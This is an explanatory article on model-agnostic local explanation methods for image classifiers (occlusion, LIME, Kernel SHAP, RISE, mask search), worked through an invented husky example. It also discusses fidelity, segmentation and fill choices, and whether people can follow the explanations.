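# Model-agnostic local explanations for image classifiers and whether people can follow them

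## What does it mean to explain one decision of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "husky", "wolf" or "electric guitar". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until their labels match the ones people supplied. Nobody can tell why a classifier chose a particular label just by reading its weights. A local explanation is an account of why a classifier gave one image its label. It may be an overlay marking the regions that influenced the label, a short rule, or a few similar pictures from the training data. A method for producing such explanations is model-agnostic if it works on any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

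Accuracy alone does not show whether a classifier gets its answers for a sensible reason. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. It would have scored well on test photographs with the same bias. An explanation pointing to the snow could expose the fault if it is true to the classifier and a person can follow it, but an explanation can have either property without the other.

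### From pixels to a score

A photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore amounts to 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes one number for each class, the class score or logit, which may be positive or negative. A final step called softmax turns the logits $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

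$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

For example, three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0 receive probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier uses the class with the highest probability as the label.

That probability need not be high. Ribeiro and colleagues gave one photograph to Inception, a Google network of the mid-2010s, and got 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, so the top label was wrong. Because the probabilities sum to 1, one can fall merely because another class's logit has risen, so an explanation of the logit may differ from an explanation of the probability. Researchers differ on which to explain. Sarpong and Commey (2026) choose the logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide the credit for a prediction among parts of the input, while Ribeiro and colleagues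 choose the probability.

### A husky in three segments

Few people could make sense of an explanation that weighed 150,528 numbers one by one. Many methods therefore group neighbouring, similar pixels into segments, also called superpixels, and treat each segment as a unit. An experimenter can't remove a segment from an image, but can paint over it, usually in a single colour, and run the classifier again. *LIMETREE* (2025), a paper on explaining several classes at once, codes each segment as 1 if it stays and 0 if it is painted over, so a short string of ones and zeros describes each altered picture.

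Suppose a photograph of a husky has three segments: the head (H), the body (B) and the snow (S). These allow 2³ = 8 versions of the picture. The scores below are invented examples of the probability that a classifier gives to "husky".

| Visible segments | Code (H, B, S) | Score for "husky" |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body and snow | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 |
| Head and body | 1, 1, 0 | 0.85 |
| Head and snow | 1, 0, 1 | 0.85 |
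| Body and snow | 0, 1, 1 | 0.70 |
| Head only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 |
| Body only | 0, 1, 0 | 0.10 |
| Snow only | 0, 0, 1 | 0.10 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 |

The head's effect on the score depends on which other parts of the picture are visible. Adding the head to an empty picture raises the score by 0.75, from 0.05 to 0.80. Covering it in the complete picture lowers it by only 0.20, from 0.90 to 0.70, because the body and snow together still produce a high score. The body and snow each add just 0.05 to an empty picture, but together they add 0.65. To give the head a single importance value, a method has to choose one of these comparisons or average over them, and methods do so differently.

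The scores also depend on what the experimenter uses to cover parts of the image. Sarpong and Commey use the term "value function" for a rule that gives a score to every set of visible features, and they stress that any such rule includes a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent. Grey patches and blurred patches could produce different tables of scores for the same photograph and classifier.

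### One decision or the whole classifier

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish local from global interpretability. Global interpretability means knowing which patterns hold in general, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a lender rejected a particular loan application.

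The husky table is local in this sense because it covers eight versions of one photograph, and the same classifier might respond quite differently to a husky on grass. Ribeiro and colleagues note more generally that a feature that matters across the whole classifier may be unimportant for a given image, and vice versa. They propose showing people a varied selection of local explanations to give an impression of the whole classifier, but this doesn't establish how it behaves in other cases.

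### Three kinds of access

Some explanation methods need only the classifier's outputs. The experimenter sends in altered versions of an image, records the scores and builds the explanation from them. The husky table requires only these scores. LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, is one such method. It fits a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the classifier on altered versions of one image. These methods are model-agnostic, so they work on a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or a commercial service whose owner reveals only its outputs.

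People often call image classifiers black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses the term for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. A network with published weights is a black box only in the first sense. A model-agnostic method uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way in both cases.

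Gradient methods need access to the inside of the classifier. The gradient is the list of rates at which a class score would change if each pixel value changed very slightly, and software computes it by working backwards through the layers of the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several of these methods. The simplest displays the gradient itself as a heatmap, an overlay that marks how much each region counted for the label. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, takes the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer, an inner layer that still roughly preserves where things are in the picture. Both methods are post-hoc, meaning that a user can apply them to an existing classifier, but neither is model-agnostic, because neither works on a random forest or on a server that returns only probabilities.

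The remaining approach is to build a classifier that explains itself. A prototype network stores patches of training images, called prototypes, and computes its scores from how similar a new picture is to them. The prototypes then serve as the explanation, for example by showing that a region of the picture resembles a known husky's ear. Rudin favours self-explaining models for high-stakes decisions because, she argues, their explanations are faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against assuming this. In their field, language processing, researchers had treated attention (the weights a network gives to different parts of an input) as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. In their view, a self-explaining model has to pass the same tests as any other explanation.

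Gradient heatmaps and prototype networks are not model-agnostic, but they are relevant here because researchers compare model-agnostic methods against them. The comparison matters most to people who can choose which kind of method to use. A hospital that commissions its own classifier could ask for a prototype network from the start, whereas an outside auditor may have access only to the classifier's outputs and so need a model-agnostic method.

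### Fidelity

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier does. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration present a framework for judging explanations in medical devices. They distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which is how well the classifier performs its task. An explanation of a wrong label can have high fidelity, and it needs to if people are to use it to find the classifier's faults.

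When an explanation makes its own predictions, its fidelity can be measured by counting how often they match the classifier's. Take the rule "the label is husky whenever the head is visible", and assume that the classifier's label is "husky" for the five versions that score 0.70 or more and something else for the other three. The rule agrees with the classifier in seven cases out of eight. It fails on the version showing body and snow, where the head is covered but the label is still "husky". This is one of only three versions that differ from the original photograph by a single segment. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning that an explanation must match the classifier's behaviour near the image being explained, so errors on nearby versions damage it most.

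Agreement on labels is a coarse measure. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compares probabilities instead, using the root mean square error between the classifier's output $\hat{y}^r_i$ and the surrogate's output $\hat{y}^s_i$ on $m$ artificial inputs near the original:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\hat{y}^r_i - \hat{y}^s_i\right)^2}$$

The paper sets $m$, the number of inputs, at 50,000, but eight are enough for the husky. A lower error means higher fidelity. If a surrogate predicts 0.85 whenever the head is visible and 0.10 otherwise, its error is about 0.21. Almost all of that comes from one input, for which the surrogate predicts 0.10 and the classifier gives 0.70.

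A surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its reasoning. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again from age and criminal history, but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race, so a surrogate that relied on race could reproduce most of the predictions while misdescribing how the model made them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers rely, often without saying so, on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Rudin's example shows how this assumption can fail. Model-agnostic methods have access only to a model's outputs, so they cannot fully confirm that an explanation matches its reasoning.

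Rudin also argues, more broadly, that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This argument is strong against global explanations but weaker against local ones. In the husky example, the rule "The head is visible, or else both body and snow are" reproduces all eight labels, yet nobody could use it in place of the classifier on another photograph. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that strict faithfulness cannot be achieved, and suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, for which inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

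People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the classifier made its decision, by whether it looks right. Researchers call agreement with what people expect plausibility. Lago and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information printed in the background of the scan. A heatmap that highlighted the background would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would correctly show what the classifier used. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that a score based on overlap with the object people consider relevant unfairly penalises a faithful explanation of a bad classifier.

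### Following an explanation

Following an explanation means working through it to arrive at the classifier's output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) defines a strict version of this for whole models, which he calls simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses a similar definition, in which a human can inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output. No type of model is guaranteed to be easy to follow. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

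Forward simulation, a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, applies the same standard to explanations. A person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. Someone who knows that a classifier mistakes huskies in snow for wolves should answer "wolf" for a husky in snow. Experimenters have to make sure that the explanation does not reveal the answer, because explanations sometimes include such clues. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that LIME displays a predicted probability that almost reveals the label.

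By this standard, a rule differs greatly from a heatmap. The head rule lets a viewer predict the label for any version of the husky image that it covers, whereas a viewer given a heatmap with a bright head must first guess how the brightness bears on the label. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they show where the evidence lies but not how the network used it.

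### Faithful but unreadable, readable but false

A decision tree is a chain of yes/no tests in which each answer leads to the next test and the last one to a result. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, proved that any neural network has an exactly equivalent tree, so the tree has perfect fidelity to the network. This is easiest to see in networks built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit then tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. Once all the answers are known, the network reduces to a single linear formula.

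For a toy network that Aytekin trained to approximate y = x², the tree had 16 end points. After he removed the impossible ones, five were left, few enough to see that the network had not learned the curve's symmetry. However, the tree's size doubles with every unit, so a first layer of 64 filters alone produces at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion, before pruning. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) introduced a conversion that is exact up to machine precision and uses far less memory, though hardware still limits the size of network it can handle.

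Following only the path that a single image takes through the tree does not help much here, although Lipton notes that a path can be short even when the tree is vast. If each of the 64 tests weighs all 150,528 numbers of a small photograph, a reader has to follow more than nine million multiplications before reaching the second layer.

Guided Backprop, a gradient method, has the opposite defect. It works backwards through the network, setting negative values to zero at each ReLU unit, and produces heatmaps that trace the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues tested it on a later version of Inception. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those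 from Guided Backprop stayed almost the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no classifier. For a picture of a junco, a small songbird, the heatmap still showed a crisp outline of the bird after the network's learning was destroyed, so the outline is not good evidence of why the trained network chose its label.

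## How can a classifier be explained by covering parts of the image?

Covering methods hide parts of an image and record how the classifier's score changes. If the classifier gave every image the same score, covering a region would change nothing, so no region would rank above another. The explanation therefore depends on what the classifier has learned, whereas Guided Backprop's outline of the junco might not. The methods differ in what they cover and how they turn the scores into an explanation, and these differences can change the result considerably.

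### Occlusion

The simplest method covers one region at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. They wanted to know whether a network located the object itself or relied on its surroundings. If $f$ is the score for the class, $x$ the image and $x_{\setminus R}$ the same image with region $R$ covered, the importance of the region is the drop in score:

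$$a_R = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of the correct label fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's inner layers responded to the lettering on the car, but the label depended most on the wheel. Covering parts of the image can reveal such a dependence without access to the inner layers.

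The experimenter has to choose the size of the square. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the classifier to recognise it, while a large one covers the object and its surroundings together. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) compared occlusion with other methods using a 64 by 64 pixel square, moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, that gives 441 positions, each needing one query to the classifier.

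In the husky example, covering only the head in the complete photograph lowers the score by 0.20, while covering only the body or only the snow lowers it by 0.05. These numbers correctly measure the effect of removing each segment alone, but they don't show redundancy between segments. The body and snow look almost irrelevant only because the classifier can use the head instead, just as it can use them in place of the head.

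### LIME

LIME covers many segments at once, in random combinations, and then works out how much each one contributed. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into segments.
2. LIME draws random strings of ones and zeros, with one digit for each segment.
3. For each string, it makes a copy of the image and paints over the segments coded 0.
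4. The classifier scores every copy.
5. Each copy receives a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original image.
6. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the scores from the strings, using only a few segments. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

LIME is commonly run with 50 segments and 1,000 altered copies. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) took these defaults from LIME's published code. The original LIME paper first picks at random how many segments to leave visible, then chooses which ones. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) describes a procedure that decides at random, separately for each segment, whether to cover it. If each of 50 segments has an even chance of being covered, nearly every copy has between 15 and 35 segments covered, so few copies closely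 resemble the photograph that LIME is supposed to explain.

Formally, the explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate $g$, chosen from a family $G$ of simple models, that minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier near the image. The second, $\Omega$, penalises complexity. For linear surrogates $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, the first term is a weighted sum of squared errors:

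$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is its string of ones and zeros, and $D$ is a distance from the original. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as more of the image is covered. Ribeiro and colleagues impose a strict limit of $K$ segments by making $\Omega$ infinite for any model that uses more. Finding the best $K$ segments exactly is too slow, so they choose them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients by ordinary least squares. With $K$ set to 10, the explanation of Inception's "electric guitar" label highlighted the fretboard of the acoustic guitar, which suggests why the network confused acoustic and electric guitars.

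The husky has only eight versions, so random sampling is unnecessary. If all eight count equally and the model may use all three segments, the best linear fit is:

$$\text{score} \approx 0.05 + 0.61\,H + 0.19\,B + 0.19\,S$$

Each coefficient is the difference between two average scores. The four versions that show the head average 0.85 and the four without it average 0.24, so the head's coefficient is 0.61. The fit has an $R^2$ of about 0.85, so it accounts for about 85% of the variation in the eight scores.

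However, the linear model predicts 0.43 for the version with body and snow, where the classifier gives 0.70, and 1.04 for the complete photograph, which is not a possible probability. A linear model adds a fixed amount for each segment, so it can't represent how the body and snow raise the classifier's probability far more together than separately. A small decision tree could represent this if it were used as the surrogate. If the limit $K$ were 1, LIME would keep only the head, with the same coefficient of 0.61, and the prediction for body and snow would drop to 0.24.

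Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the explanation matches the classifier's outputs on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. They also point out that segments cannot express every reason for a label. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", the evidence is the colour of the whole picture, and no choice of visible segments would explain it.

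### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

The weights and penalties in LIME are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out to derive them from properties an explanation should have. They consider explanations that, like LIME's, start from a base value and add one number per feature, and they state three requirements. Local accuracy requires the base value and the numbers to add up to the classifier's score for the original input. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to receive zero. Consistency requires that if the classifier changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, that feature's number does not fall.

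Only one set of numbers meets all three. These are the Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For $M$ segments, the value of segment $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all segments, $S$ here stands for any set of visible segments that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only those segments are visible.

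The formula is easier to follow as an average over orders. Suppose someone uncovers the husky picture one segment at a time. There are six possible orders, and the head comes first, second and last in two each. The head adds 0.75 to the score when it comes first or second, and 0.20 when it comes last, so its Shapley value is (4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.20) / 6, or 0.567. The body adds 0.05 in five of the six orders and 0.60 in the order snow, body, head, so its value is 0.142. The snow has the same value. The three values sum to 0.85, which is the difference between the score for the complete photograph, 0.90, and the score for the fully covered one, 0.05.

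Local accuracy rules out the equally weighted fit's impossible 1.04, but it does not make the Shapley values good at predicting other versions of the image. The base value plus the values for the body and snow comes to 0.33, which is even further from the true 0.70 than the linear fit's prediction. The snow's Shapley value of 0.142 is an average of five small contributions and one large one, and the average alone does not show that pattern.

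With 50 segments there are about a million billion versions, so computing the values exactly is out of the question. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating them, uses the same kind of regression as LIME with a different weight for each version:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)}$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of visible segments. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete picture, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier on both. For the husky, the other six versions all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns 0.567, 0.142 and 0.142. With more segments, the weight is greatest for versions that show almost everything or almost nothing, whereas LIME's kernel gives high weight only to those that show almost everything.

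The theorem guarantees a unique answer only after someone has decided what a covered segment looks like. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a set of visible features as the average output over inputs that share those features. Painting the rest in one colour replaces this average with the output for a single picture. This assumes that the features are independent and the model is linear, and neither assumption is realistic for neighbouring patches of a photograph.

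### RISE

LIME and Kernel SHAP can't produce an explanation finer than the segments they start from. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, dispenses with both the segments and the surrogate. It darkens random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving each one a weight equal to the score that the classifier returned. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the expected score over all masks $M$ that leave it visible, and RISE estimates it from $N$ random masks:

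$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel of the image $I$ is multiplied by the mask's value there. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which places many such methods in one framework, notes that the equality is exact only for masks of ones and zeros, but RISE's masks also have values in between.

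RISE starts with a grid of 7 by 7 cells and turns each cell on or off with equal probability, because switching single pixels at random would create too many possible masks and could cause erratic responses in the network. RISE then enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image and cuts out a window at a random position, so the cell borders fall in different places each time.

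Petsiuk and colleagues used the method on a photograph of sheep in which a network had also detected a cow. The heatmap for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

RISE, applied to all eight versions of the husky picture, gives the head a value of 0.85 and the body and snow 0.64 each. Each value is the classifier's average score when that segment is visible, with nothing subtracted. A segment that the classifier ignored would still receive 0.54, the average of all eight scores, so a value well above zero does not show that a segment is important. Only the differences between values in the same heatmap are meaningful.

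| Calculation for the husky | Head | Body | Snow | Meaning of each number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Drop when only this segment disappears |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Average score with the segment minus average without it |
| Shapley value | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Average gain over all orders of uncovering |
| RISE | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Average score when the segment is visible |

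All four calculations rank the head first, with the body and snow tied behind it. Only occlusion's figure for the head can be subtracted from the full score of 0.90 to get the score for "husky" with the head covered, which is 0.70.

The number of masks RISE needs is less settled. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard networks, and chose both numbers by experiment. They say that the many queries make the method slow and that its heatmaps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects differ in size. Three independent runs gave nearly identical average scores on their benchmarks, but individual heatmaps could still vary between runs because the scores are averaged over thousands of images.

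Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, measured that variation on a weather forecasting model rather than an image classifier. They computed heatmaps from two independent sets of masks and correlated them. With 32 masks the average correlation was about 0.06, so the two heatmaps had almost nothing in common. With 1,024 masks it was 0.68. These numbers don't carry over to photographs, because the grid had 648 cells against the 49 in RISE and the formula was different, subtracting the averages. More masks should still make heatmaps of photographs more consistent, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Halving that error takes four times as many masks.

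### Searching for one good mask

Averages over random masks describe typical behaviour. Another approach looks for a single mask with a striking effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe a "deletion game", which seeks the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept) at each pixel, and the best mask is

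$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \; \lambda \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + f_c\bigl(\Phi(x_0; m)\bigr)$$

The first term adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every deleted pixel, and the second is the classifier's score for class $c$ on the altered image $\Phi(x_0; m)$. A "preservation game" instead looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high.

The two games give different answers for the husky. Suppose the three segments are equal in size and each carries a penalty of 0.1. In the deletion game, removing only the head leaves a score of 0.70, for a total of 0.80 with the penalty. Removing the head and either the body or the snow leaves a score of 0.10 and gives the best available total, 0.30. The preservation game keeps only the head. Its mask therefore marks what is enough for the label, while the deletion mask marks what must be removed before the label is lost. The deletion game also shows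 the redundancy that the averages hide, but its two best answers are tied and the method would display only one.

Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent, typically taking 300 small steps, each in a direction that improves the total. They call their method model-agnostic, but each step needs the classifier's gradient, so access to inputs and outputs alone is not enough.

An unrestricted search also tends to find unnatural inputs that lower the score without removing the evidence. In one case the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it should have hidden a pole but instead left the pole in place and added sharp marks to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by building the mask at low resolution, penalising irregular shapes and shifting the mask slightly at random during the search, so that it could not depend on an exact arrangement of pixels.

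These repairs add more penalties, each with its own strength to choose. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that the score, the area and the smoothness of a mask have no common unit, so nobody can say what a given balance between them means. They fix the area instead. For a fraction $a$ of the image $\Omega$, they look for the smooth mask that gives the highest score $\Phi$, and then for the smallest area that reaches a chosen score $\Phi_0$:

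$$m_a = \arg\max_{\lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|,\; m \in \mathcal{M}} \Phi(m \otimes x), \qquad a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a \otimes x) \ge \Phi_0\}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sufficiently smooth masks, and $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. To the extent that the search has succeeded, no smaller region would have reached the same score. For a photograph of a porcupine, a mask showing about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole picture did, so the rest of the image was, on balance, evidence against the label. The method requires a lot of computation, because each mask takes 1,600 steps and the paper uses a separate mask for each of six areas.

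Recent methods search for good masks without gradients. A greedy search tries every remaining segment, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats. With 64 segments this takes 2,080 queries, and the search can miss evidence that works only in combination. For example, the husky's body and the snow each score 0.10 alone, so both would look worthless at the first step. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which scores whole sets of a fixed size. TRACE draws random sets, keeps the best ones, and makes their segments more likely to be drawn in the next round. It returns the best set it finds within a limited number of queries, which may not be the best possible set.

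### How the segments change the answer

Segmentation algorithms group pixels by colour and position, without using the classifier. The regions in a LIME heatmap therefore follow the edges in the photograph regardless of what the classifier has learned. Only the choice of which segments to highlight depends on the classifier, so a neat fit around a dog's head is evidence about the segmentation algorithm rather than the classifier.

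Segments can also fit badly. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work with medical images, reports that noise in a picture changes the sizes of the segments and therefore the regions that LIME marks as relevant. Partly hidden objects also cause problems. *LIMEcraft* lets the user outline the object, such as a skin lesion, and subdivides the picture from there. This helps when the user knows which boundaries matter, but it also lets the user's expectations influence the explanation.

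Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how segmentation affects LIME explanations of scanned pages. They trained a ResNet-50 network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 documents in 16 categories, and explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused. They compared two standard segmentation algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with segments designed for documents, which were either regular grids or boxes that text-recognition software placed around blocks of text. For each segmentation, they ran LIME repeatedly with new random samples and checked whether it ranked the segments in the same order, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings.

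| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes with a 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to segments that match the structure of the page, but in their results the number of segments seems to matter at least as much. The most stable result came from a plain grid of 16 cells, which ignores the text, while adding a fine grid to the text boxes lowered agreement below that of SLIC. A regression with 16 unknowns needs fewer samples than one with hundreds. The $R^2$ values are also hard to compare, because each surrogate has its own set of altered pages, made from its own segments. They measure how well a linear model fits the classifier on each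 set, so they don't show which explanation is closest to the classifier on the same inputs.

Stronger evidence for text boxes comes from a known flaw in the collection. Many of its pages carry identification codes that differ by category, and earlier studies had found that networks rely on these codes and lose accuracy when they are obscured. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important segment on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the background, which diluted its effect. The comparison shows that segmentation alone can determine whether an auditor notices a shortcut. Because the researchers picked the 15 pages by the text-box result, it doesn't show how often LIME with text boxes misses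 a code or ranks one too high.

If text boxes are the only segments, LIME never covers the rest of the page, so it can't show whether the classifier relies on a logo or a ruled line outside the boxes.

### How the fill changes the answer

LIME users cover segments in different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues grey them out, Telnoff and colleagues paint them black, and the default that Lindl and colleagues describe replaces each segment with its own average colour. That default can fail badly on an even surface. The average colour of a patch of snow is nearly white, so the covered patch still looks like snow. If a classifier depended on the snow, its output would hardly change, and the explanation would make the snow seem unimportant.

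Black and grey patches remove the colour but add a sharp-edged shape. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region revealed on a plain background may lead a classifier to predict "balloon". Blurring avoids hard edges, but they found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring does not really remove the evidence.

Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills for covered segments, including black, the average colour of the segment, the image or the neighbouring segments, and several kinds of median. None of the eight led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important segment in one photograph of a sticking plaster. They explain that a fill fails when it resembles what it replaces or when the segment's shape reveals its content.

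One solution is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the covered region with plausible content. Agarwal and Nguyen combined inpainting with LIME in a method called LIME-G. Lindl and colleagues replaced LIME-G's inpainting model with a newer one, LaMa, and named the result LILI. They found that better inpainting can restore the object that was meant to be hidden. Where the segment left a thin rim of some rose hips uncovered, LaMa used the rim to paint the rose hips back in. LILI therefore enlarges each covered region by a few pixels. With 8 extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the classifier's confidence dropped.

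Their tests used InceptionV3 and photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance between 10,000 real photographs and 50,000 altered ones. This distance is lower when an Inception network produces more similar features for the two sets. LILI scored 6.7, ordinary LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5. Inpainting alone therefore did not ensure more realistic pictures, since the older inpainting model in LIME-G did worse than ordinary LIME's plain patches of average colour.

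They judged the explanations on 100 photographs. They cropped each photograph to the highlighted region and gave better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognised with confidence. Lower scores are better, and the average was −1.82 for LILI with 3 extra pixels and −1.63 for LIME. This gain corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same confidence, but it is small compared with how much scores varied between photographs. With 8 extra pixels, the setting that had removed the rose hips, LILI's average was only −1.69. LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation on a modern graphics processor, compared with 4.4 for LIME. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes for each explanation of an Inception prediction.

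Covering a husky's head with a grey patch tests how the classifier reacts to a damaged photograph. Inpainting replaces the head with whatever a generative model predicts is likely there, which creates a more realistic but different photograph. Someone who wants to know how the classifier behaves on ordinary pictures has good reason to prefer inpainting, but must then account for the behaviour of both models.

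### Samples, kernel width and unstable explanations

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same image and classifier can disagree. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this noise because of its distance weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that the fitting involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook, and the agreement of 0.43 with Quickshift on documents supports this. Agreement can be higher on photographs. Lindl and colleagues explained each of 100 photographs ten times with the same segments. The rankings of the ten leading segments had an average concordance of 0.89 for LIME, 0.85 for LILI and 0.72 for LIME-G, where 1 is complete agreement. LILI and LIME-G probably scored lower because an inpainted segment looks different depending on which of its neighbours are also missing.

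More samples reduce this disagreement. Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of samples from 100 to 8,000 and found that agreement rose steadily, and faster with fewer segments. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that with many samples LIME's explanations settle close to a fixed limit, and they gave a formula for it. The limit resembles integrated gradients, a gradient method, summed over each segment. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, because the limit depends on the segments and a linear surrogate cannot represent the husky's body and snow, however many copies are sampled.

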